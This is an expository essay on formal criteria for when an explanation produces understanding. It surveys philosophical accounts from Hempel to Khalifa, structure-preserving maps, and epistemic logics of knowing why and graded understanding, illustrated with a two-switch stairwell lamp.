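# Formal criteria for when an explanation yields understanding

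## Explanation, understanding and vocabulary

An explanation is a set of statements, or a model, that someone offers to account for why something happens or how a system behaves. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one might cite the moisture in the air, the make-up of the bar, and a general law that connects both with rust. Understanding is a state of the recipient, the person or system that receives the explanation. A recipient may never reach it even if every statement in the explanation is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars think that the Greek word *episteme*, which translators of Plato and Aristotle usually render as "knowledge", is closer to what English speakers now call understanding. Computer scientists took up the topic much later, through explainable AI, the field that produces explanations of AI systems' decisions.

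An experiment from that field shows that a correct explanation can fail to produce understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of artificial data that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A coloured band on each graph marked the stretch that supposedly decided the classification. The researchers had built both the data and the classifier, so they knew the true stretch, and they gave different groups bands that overlapped with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without it. Correctness mattered, since people with the 70 and 55 percent bands did worse than people with perfect ones. But only some of the 51 people who saw only perfect bands predicted well above chance. Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding,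 because some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

So what must hold, beyond the explanation's being correct, for a recipient to understand?

### Understanding and its neighbours

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes three uses of the verb "understand". "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at two" attributes little more than a piece of knowledge. "I understand why the house burnt down" attributes understanding why, which concerns one particular thing and the reason for it. "She understands politics" attributes a grasp of a whole subject, which resembles a system of interdependent parts. A claim to understand how a machine works falls somewhere between the last two, since it usually starts with one behaviour and extends to the parts that produce it. In *Types of understanding*,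 Baumberger argues that understanding why and understanding a subject do not reduce to each other, and that neither is a form of knowledge.

Understanding differs from knowledge most obviously in a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook but understands very little. The two can differ even when the memorised fact is itself an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Bradford Skow's example of a strip of litmus paper that has turned red. Someone can know why it turned red, because they know it touched acid, and still not understand why, because they have no idea how acid turns the paper red. Philosophers disagree about how much this example proves, but it at least makes "knows a correct explanation" a doubtful definition of "understands".

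The sense of understanding is the feeling that one understands. Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can resolve someone's perplexity as thoroughly as a good one, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt later answered that the feeling is distinct from understanding itself, and that a person can have either without the other. For Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, understanding is the ability to draw correct inferences about something, above all about what would happen if this or that were different. The feeling is only a fallible signal that one has this ability, but it tells people when to stop looking for more information, which they must do at some point. When the signal is wrong, the result is what *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) calls an illusion of understanding, a belief that one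 understands which diverges from one's actual understanding.

### A lamp with two switches

Ylikoski's "ability to draw correct inferences" is a good start, but inferences are drawn from statements, which are made of words. Logic has exact terms for all three, and a very small system is enough to introduce them.

A stairwell lamp has one switch downstairs and another upstairs, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. An electrician would describe the arrangement by its wiring. Two wires, A and B, run between the switches. The downstairs switch connects the power supply to wire A when up and to wire B when down. The upstairs switch connects the lamp to wire B when up and to wire A when down. Current reaches the lamp only if both switches are connected to the same wire.

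| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch touches | Upstairs switch touches | Lamp | Switches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | B | A | off | 0 |
| up | down | A | A | on | 1 |
| down | up | B | B | on | 1 |
| up | up | A | B | off | 2 |

The last two columns suggest a different, one-line description: the lamp is on exactly when the number of raised switches is odd.

Both descriptions are correct and agree about the lamp in every row, but they help with different questions. Suppose a guest asks why flipping either switch always changes the lamp. With the odd-number description, the guest only needs to see that a flip changes the number by one, which turns odd into even or even into odd. With the wiring description, the guest has to follow each switch from wire to wire. Now suppose a mouse gnaws through wire A. Anyone who knows the wiring can work out that the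 lamp will light only when the downstairs switch is down and the upstairs switch is up, but the odd-number description alone isn't enough to work that out.

The two descriptions use different vocabularies. A vocabulary, or signature, is the set of basic symbols in which people write statements about a subject. The electrician's vocabulary has symbols for each wire and for a switch touching it, while the other has "the number of raised switches", "odd" and "even". Both have a symbol for the lamp being on. A theory is a set of statements in one vocabulary, together with everything that follows from them. A statement follows from a theory, or the theory entails it, when the statement is true in every situation that makes the whole theory true (*The Institutional Approach*, 2018). So "with both switches up, the lamp is off" belongs to the wiring theory, although it isn't one of the wiring rules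 listed above. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of sentences in some vocabulary or a situation that makes those sentences true. One of its examples is the sentence "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane".

Logicians call such a situation a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces the idea with the sentence "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until one learns that "he" is a certain Alfonso Arblaster and "they" are the pigeons in his loft. A structure supplies that missing information for every symbol in a vocabulary, and so settles which statements are true. The stairwell in the table is one structure. The house next door, where the electrician mounted the upstairs switch upside down, is another, and there the lamp is on when the number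 of raised switches is even. The odd-number theory is false in that house, however well it works in this one. (Logicians also call a structure a "model" of any theory it makes true, which is an unfortunate word in a field where "model" usually means an AI system or a scientific model.)

A translation is a rule that turns the symbols or statements of one vocabulary into those of another. For example, a translation can turn "both switches touch the same wire" into "the number of raised switches is odd", and "the switches touch different wires" into "the number of raised switches is even". It then turns the electrician's statement that the lamp is on exactly when both switches touch the same wire into the one-line description. But "wire A carries the current" has no translation. In the two middle rows of the table, the current runs through different wires, but each row has one switch up, so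 no statement about the number of raised switches is true in one row and false in the other.

### Maps that preserve structure

One could pair up the words of two vocabularies in any way at all, and most pairings would be useless. What separates the useful ones? Mathematicians have a standard answer, the structure-preserving map or morphism, and Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann (2025), in *Morphisms (Should Be) Everywhere*, want philosophers to adopt it. The condition is a single equation:

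φ(a · b) = φ(a) ⋆ φ(b)

The map φ takes things from one domain to another. The dot stands for a way of combining things in the first domain, and the star for a way of combining them in the second. The left side is the result of combining a and b and then applying φ, while the right side is the result of applying φ to a and b separately and then combining them. The map preserves structure if the two sides are equal for every a and b.

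Logarithms are the classic case. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so log 100 is 2 and log 1000 is 3. Multiply 100 by 1000 and take the logarithm of the result, 100,000, and the answer is 5. Take the two logarithms first and add them, and the answer is again 5:

log 100 + log 1000 = log 100,000

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Before calculators, this saved people a lot of work, because adding by hand is faster and less error-prone than multiplying, and they could look up the logarithms in printed tables. The mapping also loses no information, since each logarithm corresponds to exactly one number.

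Other maps preserve an operation but discard a lot of information. One such map sends each whole number to "odd" or "even". Under it, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes odd + even = odd, and the same rule holds for any odd and any even number. Nobody can recover the 7 from the word "odd", but anyone who only wants to know whether a sum is odd can calculate with the two words alone. A map that sends whole numbers below 5 to "small" and the rest to "large" does not preserve addition. Under it, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes small + small = small, while 3 + 4 = 7 becomes small + small = large. There is no rule for adding "small" to "small", so a person who kept only those words could not calculate with them.

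Whether the lamp is on depends only on whether the number of raised switches is even or odd. If both switches are down and someone flips the downstairs one, one switch is up, so the number is odd. We get the same answer by describing the first position as "even" and replacing that word with "odd". This works from every position and for either switch, so someone who reasons only with the two words will always correctly predict what a flip does to the lamp.

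Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann believe that maps of this kind lie behind all understanding. On their account, to explain something is to find a path through an easier domain that a morphism links to the harder one, and to understand something is to give oneself such an explanation. A reader can therefore check every line of a mathematical proof and still not see why it works, because the reader has not joined the steps into a single whole. Their account also suggests the central proposal of this subject. If an explanation is a theory in a vocabulary, perhaps a recipient understands it when a structure-preserving map takes that vocabulary into one in which the recipient can already reason.

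As it stands, the proposal is too permissive. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann call the existence of a morphism sufficient as well as necessary, and warn that any narrower condition will run into counterexamples. But the map that sends every whole number to 0 preserves addition, since 0 + 0 = 0, and a person whose whole idea of addition was that 0 + 0 = 0 would understand next to nothing about it. A usable criterion has to specify which structure must be preserved, and that presumably depends on what the recipient wants to be able to do. An electrician needs an explanation that includes the wires, which a guest on the stairs can do without.

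### What an exact criterion would be for

People can usually tell whether they have understood something, but less reliably than they suppose, which is one reason to want formal criteria. The philosopher Trout argues that the sense of understanding drives people's acceptance of explanations although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good one, and traces this sense partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. In the experiment with the coloured bands, Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only in the group whose bands were perfect. An ordinary user cannot check whether an explanation is correct, and so cannot know when to trust the feeling of understanding.

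Comparing explanations is harder still without a criterion. Ylikoski offers a rough measure, by which understanding is deeper the more questions a person can answer about what would happen if things were different, and the more varied those questions are. By that measure, neither description of the lamp is better in every respect. The wiring description is more useful when a wire breaks. But if an electrician adds a third switch on the landing, of a type that crosses the two wires over when it is up, the odd-number description remains true unchanged, while the wiring description has to be extended. Developers of explainable AI routinely compare explanations by their correctness instead, which is easier to score, but Baer and colleagues give some reason to doubt that ranking explanations by correctness matches ranking them by understanding. Lowering correctness from 70 to 55 percent did not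 further worsen people's predictions, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Barbiero and colleagues attribute ill-posed questions and cluttered classifications across the field to the lack of exact definitions.

Researchers sometimes claim to understand how part of a neural network works. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann, however, think it "practically hopeless" to map the many-dimensional spaces inside such systems onto anything a human can interpret. Nobody can test either claim without first settling what the map must preserve and what a person must be able to do with it.

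## Cases in which a correct explanation brings no understanding

Philosophers have tried to settle what a person must be able to do to understand an explanation mainly by arguing from cases. When someone proposes a condition for understanding, critics look for a person who meets it without understanding, which would show that it is not sufficient, or a person who understands without meeting it, which would show that it is not necessary. Skow's litmus paper example, for instance, is a case against sufficiency. The evidence in these arguments consists of judgements about who understands what, so defenders can change the condition or deny the judgement, and philosophers have often done both.

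### Deduction from laws

Most of the modern debate starts from a model of explanation that Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), called deductive-nomological ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). In this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true statements of particular facts and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The conclusion would not follow without the laws.

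Hempel borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing glasses. When Dewey took them out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, and then shrank back in. The glasses were hot, they had trapped cool air, and a film of soap sealed the rims. These particular facts, together with the laws of gases and heat exchange, imply that the trapped air first warmed and expanded, pushing the film outwards, and then cooled and contracted. According to Hempel, the argument shows that the event "was to be expected", and in this sense enables us to understand why it happened. Hempel also recalls a dialogue by Galileo about gunners who knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo could derive this from laws of motion, and so understood it.

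When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. We can explain the shadow's length by deducing it from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines (10 / tan 30° ≈ 17.3). We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length (17.3 × tan 30° ≈ 10). The second deduction is as valid as the first and uses the same laws, yet nobody understands why the pole is 10 metres high by learning how long its shadow is. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with making this problem of asymmetry clear in the early 1960s.

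The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes an argument that a storm is approaching because the barometer is falling rapidly and, whenever it does, a storm is approaching. Someone who reasons like this has good grounds for expecting the storm but no idea why it is coming. Irrelevant premises cause a similar problem. If a magician casts a spell on some table salt, one can deduce that it will dissolve in water from the true generalisation that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, but the spell plays no part in making it dissolve.

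Hempel knew of such cases. One involves Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor can predict a fever from them, but they don't explain the fever. Hempel answered that "Koplik spots are always followed by measles" may not be a law, since injecting a little of the virus locally might produce the spots without the disease. The same answer applies to the barometer, because anyone can make one fall by pumping air out of a sealed room. The flagpole is a harder case, because the laws involved are ordinary optics and this answer doesn't apply to them.

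What Hempel said about pendulums would apply there. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds for a full swing, by the law

t = 2π√(l/g)

where t is the time, l the length and g the acceleration of a falling body. Most people would say that the length explains the time and not the reverse, on the grounds that we can alter the length at will and so control the time. Hempel replied that we can also alter the time at will, namely by altering the length, and that common sense therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one direction. This is the second way out, denying the judgement. But the reply only works if the pendulum stays where it is, as Hempel himself specified. On the Moon the same pendulum would take almost five seconds, and its length would not have changed.

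Bas van Fraassen also denied the judgement, with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that the shadow would have a certain length at a certain hour. There, the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher objects that the builder's plan explains the height and the shadow is only a clue to the plan. A deduction from the shadow and the laws of light alone explains no more than it did before.

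The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* remarks that the obvious diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, but the falling barometer does not cause the storm. Hempel could not simply add this requirement, because he hoped to define causes in terms of laws. It also would not have been enough for understanding, since the person in Skow's example knows that acid causes litmus paper to turn red but still does not understand why it does.

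### Fewer brute facts, or fewer patterns

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, took the barometer example to show conclusively that having grounds to expect something is different from understanding it, since a falling barometer lets us predict a storm without understanding why it happens. Familiarity is not understanding either. Everyone is familiar with refrigerators, but few people understand why they work, and physicists explain familiar things such as the bending of light by much less familiar electromagnetic waves. Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the total number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, physicists once had to accept three separate laws about gases. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, lets them derive all three from mechanics, and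 the motions of planets and falling bodies follow from mechanics too.

But how does one count facts? Two laws joined by "and" make one sentence. Conversely, any law S with a consequence P is equivalent to a pair of sentences, P and "if P then S". Friedman's solution was to count only sentences that are independently acceptable. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient for accepting the other. A law is atomic if it does not break up into two parts, each acceptable independently of the whole. The size of a set of laws is then the smallest number of atomic laws equivalent to it. With these definitions, a law X explains a law Y if three things hold:

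- X entails Y;
- Y is acceptable independently of X;
- adding X to the set of its own independently acceptable consequences makes that set smaller, in the sense of size just defined.

In *Explanation = unification*, Roche and Sober give a toy example in which a law L3 entails L1 and L2, scientists have separate evidence for each of the three, and all three are atomic. Adding L3 reduces the size of the consequences from two to one, because L3 alone is equivalent to the whole set, so L3 explains L1. The sentence "L1 and L2" also entails L1, but it breaks up into L1 and L2, so adding it leaves the size at two, and it explains nothing. This improves on Hempel, who had no good way to stop a conjunction from explaining its own parts.

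Kitcher pointed out in 1976 that only an atomic law can pass the third test. If X breaks up into two independently acceptable parts, both parts are among its consequences and together they are equivalent to X, so adding X changes nothing. But many explanations need several laws at once. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, follow from Newton's laws of motion together with the law of gravitation. If physicists have separate grounds for the laws of motion and for gravitation, the combination is not atomic, so by Friedman's definition it does not explain Kepler's laws, even though this was one of the cases Friedman started from.

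Roche and Sober believe that changing the definition can meet Kitcher's objection, but they have other doubts. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so deriving a gas law from it may require a "bridge law" that connects temperature with the motion of molecules. If each derivation needs its own bridge law, then replacing two laws with mechanics and two bridge laws raises the count from two to three. A bridge law in effect translates between vocabularies, but Friedman's count has no separate category for translations. Also, not every explanation unifies. For example, the correct explanation of why a certain rose and a certain fire hydrant are both red gives a separate cause for each.

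Even a repaired version would say little about recipients. Friedman's set of laws belongs to the scientific community, and he called the resulting understanding "global rather than local". A student who has memorised the laws of mechanics has the means to do with fewer brute facts and may be unable to derive a single one of them. (The related idea that understanding is compression replaces the count of laws by a count of bits.)

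Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which lines follow from which. In Newtonian mechanics, one fills in the masses and forces, writes down the equation of motion, and solves it. A deduction explains its conclusion if it belongs to the collection that derives the largest number of accepted statements from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go into the blanks. Kitcher added this requirement because otherwise the single pattern "α, therefore α" would yield every accepted statement, and every fact would explain itself.

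Kitcher answers the flagpole problem by noting that we already have patterns that derive the sizes of things from their origins, such as a builder's plans or a tree's growth, and that these also cover things that cast no shadow. A pattern that derives heights from shadows would add to the number of patterns without adding conclusions, so the best collection leaves it out. But Eric Barnes argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) that unification cannot account for asymmetry in general. One reason to think so comes from Newtonian mechanics, which lets an astronomer calculate next year's positions of the planets from this year's, or this year's from next year's. The backward pattern is as economical as the forward one and yields as many conclusions, but Mars's position next year doesn't explain its position now.

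### What the recipient can do

Other conditions concern the person directly. Michael Strevens proposes the shortest, which is that someone understands why a thing happened if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes a correct explanation to be a deduction that mirrors the way causes bring about their effect, so a person who sees why the conclusion must follow also sees how the causes produce the event. This rules out the flagpole case, because no causal process leads from the shadow to the height. It also excludes the student who has only memorised the explanation, provided that memorising isn't grasping. The condition therefore depends on what "grasp" means, and Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), complains that to analyse understanding as grasping is "to swap out an enigma for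 a mystery".

In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman (2012) gives the example of a physics novice who memorises Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one substance into another, along with some facts about raindrops and the result that a rainbow appears. Every statement is correct, but Newman thinks the novice understands rainbows about as well as someone who has memorised one grandmaster's game understands how to win at chess.

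Henk de Regt's condition excludes the novice because it requires a skill. To understand something, one must have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows the kinetic theory can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. Intelligibility depends on the scientists and on how the theory is formulated, so two equivalent formulations may not be equally intelligible.

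Newman objects that de Regt asks too much, since he also wants the person to be able to construct deductions. Someone might follow the explanation that aeroplanes stay up because the wing turns the stream of air one way and, by Newton's third law, the air pushes the wing the other way. This person can't derive anything from the theory, and to calculate the lift they would have to add up the pressure over the plane's whole surface. Newman judges that they still understand. That is plausible, but it depends on what else they can do. If they have no idea whether a slower plane gets less lift, it is hard to see what they have understood. If they do know, they have recognised a consequence without calculation, which is what de Regt's test for intelligibility requires. The example is therefore evidence against requiring deduction, but much weaker evidence against requiring the ability to recognise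 consequences without calculation.

Newman also objects that we might be able to use any test of this kind to recognise understanding and still not know what understanding consists in. Newman thinks it consists in having a mental model that contains the right causal and logical connections.

According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why p, where the reason is q, can follow another person's explanation of p, explain p in their own words, draw the conclusion p from q, and give q when asked for the reason for p. They can also do the last two in a new case with a similar reason and conclusion. In one of Hills's examples, a person accepts on someone's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected and can do little with the reason beyond repeating it.

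Hills's list makes the litmus case less clear-cut than it seemed. Someone who knows only that acid turned the paper red can give that reason when asked, and can predict what a second strip will do in the same acid. But they have no basis for predicting what acid would do to red cabbage juice, which also changes colour. They have some of the abilities on the list, but only over a narrow range of cases.

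### Is grasping more than knowing?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khalifa holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that ordinary knowledge requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, one must be able to respond to its colour, so that one would have noticed if it had been green. Abilities alone therefore don't distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge.

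Hills and Duncan Pritchard use a case of luck to try to separate knowing why from understanding why. Your house has burnt down because of faulty wiring. Almost everyone you might ask would tell you a plausible falsehood, but you happen to ask the one person who tells you the truth. Hills and Pritchard argue that you understand why the house burnt down but don't know why, since you could so easily have been misled. Other philosophers disagree, and studies have found mixed support for the claim that people's judgements of understanding tolerate luck, so it would be unwise to rely much on this example.

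The two sides are closer than they sound, since both can agree that Newman's novice lacks something. Khalifa can describe the lack as missing knowledge of how Snell's law and the raindrops together produce a rainbow, while Hills can describe it as a missing ability to reason from one to the other. Either way, the natural test is to ask the novice a question that the memorised explanation doesn't answer. Until someone specifies which questions a person must be able to answer, "grasping" is only a label for what needs explaining, not a further condition that a person can meet or fail.

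Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating understanding as all or nothing. Stephen Grimm points out that people seem to understand why their eyes are watering when they know they have been chopping onions, even if they know nothing about the mechanism. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, people would understand very little in everyday life. Others reply that these people do understand, but only a little.

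Khalifa makes this reply precise. Minimal understanding is what any understanding requires, and ideal understanding is understanding that logically could not be improved. The sentence "she understands why p" is true in a context if she has minimal understanding and comes close enough to the ideal for that context. Khalifa knows little about why his car moves beyond the use of the accelerator, which counts as understanding on the roads of Vermont but not in a repair shop. Other things being equal, one person understands better than another if they more completely grasp all the correct explanations and how these fit together. For instance, someone who can't tell whether two causes act independently or one acts only through the other understands less well than someone who can. Khalifa doesn't expect to rank everybody, since there may be no answer to who understands better when one person has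 weak evidence for a very accurate explanation and another has strong evidence for a less accurate one.

Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) proposes one necessary condition and three scales for understanding a whole subject. The person must be sufficiently committed to a theory of the subject. How well they understand it then depends on how well they can use the theory, how well the theory answers to the facts, and how well their commitment is justified. The threshold for understanding depends on context, as it does for Khalifa.

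### Without explanation, and without truth

On Baumberger's account, someone can understand a subject through a theory that explains nothing, such as a pure classification. Other philosophers have suggested that people can come to understand a thing by handling it and finding out what depends on what, before they can put this into words. Khalifa replies that understanding a subject involves nothing philosophically important beyond understanding explanations, and Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), also holds that understanding and explanation "cannot be torn apart". The dispute matters less for understanding why something is so. A mechanic who has learnt by hand what every lever does has the information that an explanation would give, whether or not they can state it. So a criterion should depend on what recipients can infer, and should not require them to recite an explanation.

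It is harder to say whether the explanation has to be true. Scientists often understand things through idealised models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as though no forces acted between them at a distance. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding, unlike knowledge, doesn't require truth. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from the shade called jonquil yellow and still show the customer what that shade is like. The sample exemplifies the colour, and in her view the ideal gas law likewise exemplifies certain features of real gases. Strevens accepts the example but accounts for it differently. He argues that the forces are too weak to affect the derivation of the gas's behaviour, so the physicist sets them to zero to show that they make no difference to it.

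Both views rule out some falsehoods. Joseph Priestley explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, and Newman finds it plausible that someone whose explanation is mostly false in this way fails to understand. Newton's mechanics is also false, strictly speaking, but it is close enough to the truth for the flight of a cannonball. The cases differ in whether the error affects the answers the person wants. The forces between molecules can be ignored in a thin gas but not in a highly compressed one, so the same idealisation helps with some questions and misleads about others. Strevens's reading fits this pattern more easily than Elgin's paint sample does, because it specifies which falsehoods are harmless.

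### Conditions for a formal criterion

These arguments have not produced a definition that everyone accepts. They do support four conditions that a formal criterion ought to meet.

1. It must be sensitive to the recipient. "Traffic" is enough to make a colleague understand why you are late, but a good lesson on type 2 diabetes may leave some students none the wiser, and Grimm attributes such differences to the concepts that the recipient already has. Hempel kept matters of this kind out of the logic of explanation because they vary from person to person. However, as Friedman replied, a psychological notion can still be objective: what it is rational to believe on given evidence is the same for anyone. Likewise, whether a particular recipient can use a particular explanation is a matter of fact.

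2. It must allow for degrees, and it should not force a ranking where one person understands more in one respect and less in another.

3. It must test use in new cases. Memorised answers otherwise pass, as they would for the novice with the rainbow.

4. It must include a link to truth. The recipient's conclusions have to be true of the thing explained, at least within a stated range of questions, and the questions should include what would happen if someone changed something. A person who thinks that the shadow determines the height of the flagpole can calculate both lengths correctly, and will go wrong only when asked what happens to the pole if the shadow gets longer.

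The proposal that understanding is a structure-preserving map into the recipient's vocabulary does well on the first condition because it explicitly mentions that vocabulary. It may also partly satisfy the third, since a structure-preserving map carries over inferences that nobody has yet drawn. But it doesn't allow for degrees of understanding, because a map either preserves a structure or doesn't. As it stands, the proposal also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. A chemist of Priestley's time could have translated the phlogiston theory perfectly into terms he reasoned with every day.

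## Logics that grade how well someone understands

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, is one way to define degrees of understanding exactly. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent (any person or system that can know things) knows that a statement φ is true if φ is true in every world the agent can't rule out. Logicians write this as Kᵢφ, where i is the agent. For example, a guest who can't see the stairwell lamp doesn't know whether it is on, because the guest can't rule out either the worlds where it is on or those where it is off.

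### Knowing why

Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, add a stock of explanations to the worlds, together with a list of which explanation accounts for which statement in which world. An agent knows why φ if two things hold:

- there is a single explanation t that explains φ in every world the agent cannot rule out;
- φ is true in all those worlds.

Knowing why something is true requires a single explanation that holds in every world the person considers possible. Suppose the lamp is dead and the guest can't tell whether the bulb has burnt out or a fuse has blown. The guest knows that there is an explanation, because there is one in each possible world. But the guest doesn't know why the lamp is dead, because no single explanation holds in both worlds. If t : φ stands for "t explains φ" and K for "the guest knows that", then K∃t(t : φ) is true but ∃tK(t : φ) is false.

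The notation t : φ comes from justification logic, where it means that t justifies believing φ. Xu and colleagues use the flagpole to distinguish justification from explanation. The length of the shadow may justify a belief about the pole's height, but it doesn't explain the height. Their formal system doesn't enforce this difference. Whoever sets up the worlds also lists what explains what, and must leave the shadow off the list to get the flagpole right. The system also doesn't require explanations to be true. The statement φ must be true, but t is a label that cannot be true or false, so "phlogiston" can be listed as an explanation of burning.

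Agents needn't know why a tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone) is true, unless the user of the logic has declared it self-evident. Some principles hold whichever tautologies the user chooses. Anyone who knows why φ also knows that φ. Anyone who knows why φ, and why φ implies ψ, knows why ψ, because the system lets explanations combine. But knowing why φ and knowing why ψ does not in general amount to knowing why both are true. For example, quantum mechanics and general relativity each explain a great deal, but putting them side by side does not produce a theory of everything. Knowing why each is true does amount to knowing why both are if the self-evident tautologies include "if φ, then if ψ, then φ and ψ".

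### A second "why"

A child hears that a house burnt down because of faulty wiring and can repeat this to friends, but cannot say why faulty wiring would cause a fire. Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Explanation*, takes this case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard and describes a logic in which understanding why φ requires two explanations, one of φ and one of why the first explains φ. As before, the same pair has to work in every world the agent cannot rule out.

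Two students, Tom and Mia, are on the stairs with the lamp. The downstairs switch is up, the upstairs switch is down, and both students can see that the lamp is on. Tom has learnt that the lamp is on exactly when both switches touch the same wire, and he knows that both now touch wire A. But he doesn't know why this rule holds. For all he knows, the shared wire completes a path for current from the supply to the lamp, or it trips a relay that lights the lamp from a separate supply.

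Tom knows why the lamp is on because "both switches touch the same wire" explains the light in both of the worlds he considers possible. He doesn't understand why it is on, because the explanation of why touching the same wire lights the lamp differs between those worlds. Mia has traced the wires and found no relay, so the same pair of explanations works in every world she still considers possible, and she understands why the lamp is on.

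Stopping at two levels is arbitrary, since someone could then ask Mia why current needs an unbroken path. Wei therefore allows longer chains, in which each explanation accounts for the one before. Minimal understanding requires one level, everyday understanding two, and "demanding" understanding at least three. Ideal understanding requires a chain that ends in something self-evident, which no further explanation could deepen.

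The 2024 logic compares people by their chains, so one person understands better than another if there is an explanation they both have that the first can extend further. Suppose Mia can take the wiring explanation a step further than Tom, while Tom can take the odd-number explanation (the lamp is on because an odd number of switches is up) a step further than Mia. Then each understands better than the other. Wei finds this counterintuitive. It seems right as a description of two people who are ahead in different respects, though it would be a contradiction if "better" meant better overall.

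### Explanations with grades

In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) replaces the chains with numbers. Each explanation t has a grade, a whole number from 0 upwards, and is available to particular agents in particular worlds. The truth conditions are as follows.

- Uᵢⁿφ, "agent i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ", is true if i knows that φ and some single explanation of grade n or higher is available to i, as an explanation of φ, in every world i cannot rule out.
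- Uᵢ^ωφ, "i ideally understands why φ", is true if Uᵢⁿφ is true for every n from 1 upwards.
- The degree to which i understands why φ is the highest n for which Uᵢⁿφ is true. It is 0 if there is no such n, and ω (infinity) if i meets every standard.
- (i ≻ j)φ, "i understands why φ better than j does", is true if j knows that φ and i's degree is higher than j's.

The first standard is the older notion of "knowing why". Wei intends the second for everyday understanding and some higher standard for a typical scientist's understanding. In 2024, ideal understanding meant having a chain of explanations that nothing could deepen. Now every explanation has a finite grade, so ideal understanding requires an endless supply of better and better explanations.

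We can give grade 1 to "both switches touch the same wire" and grade 2 to the fuller account that adds the unbroken path. The first is available to both students in all their worlds. The second is available to Mia in all of hers, but to Tom only in the world without the relay. Tom's degree is therefore 1 and Mia's is 2, so Mia understands why the lamp is on better than Tom does. Tom understands better than a neighbour who merely sees that it is on. The comparison excludes a neighbour who is asleep and doesn't know that the lamp is on, because (i ≻ j)φ requires j to know that φ.

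The grade of 0 helps restrict an operation that joins two explanations, t and s, into a looser one, t + s, which is available wherever t or s is. For the dead lamp, the operation yields "a burnt-out bulb or a blown fuse", which is available in both of the guest's worlds. Without some restriction, the guest would now know why the lamp is dead. The earlier logics avoided this by leaving the operation out. Wei keeps it but requires the joined explanation to have a lower grade than either part, or grade 0 if either part has grade 0. Two explanations of grade 1 therefore join into one of grade 0, which never supports a claim to understand because the standards start at 1.

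This solves the problem for the guest but not for an expert. Suppose an electrician also can't tell whether the bulb or the fuse has failed, but has an explanation of grade 5 for each case. The joined explanation may then have grade 4, and in the structures that Wei builds to prove completeness, joining lowers the grade by exactly one. The electrician would meet the fourth standard for understanding why the lamp is dead without knowing which part had failed. A user could prevent this by giving every joined explanation grade 0, which the rules allow but don't require.

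### Which principles hold

Anyone who meets a standard also meets all the lower ones. Nobody understands better than they themselves do, and if Mia understands better than Tom and Tom better than the neighbour, then Mia understands better than the neighbour.

Knowing that φ doesn't imply meeting even the first standard, and meeting one standard doesn't generally imply meeting the next. Wei makes one exception, for an agent's own knowledge. If Mia has an explanation of why she knows that the lamp is on (she can see it), she can meet the second standard for understanding why she knows by reflecting on that reason. Reflection doesn't let her meet any higher standard, and it doesn't help her understand why Tom knows.

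One provable principle is hard to accept. If an agent fails to meet a standard, the agent knows this:

¬Uᵢⁿφ → Kᵢ¬Uᵢⁿφ

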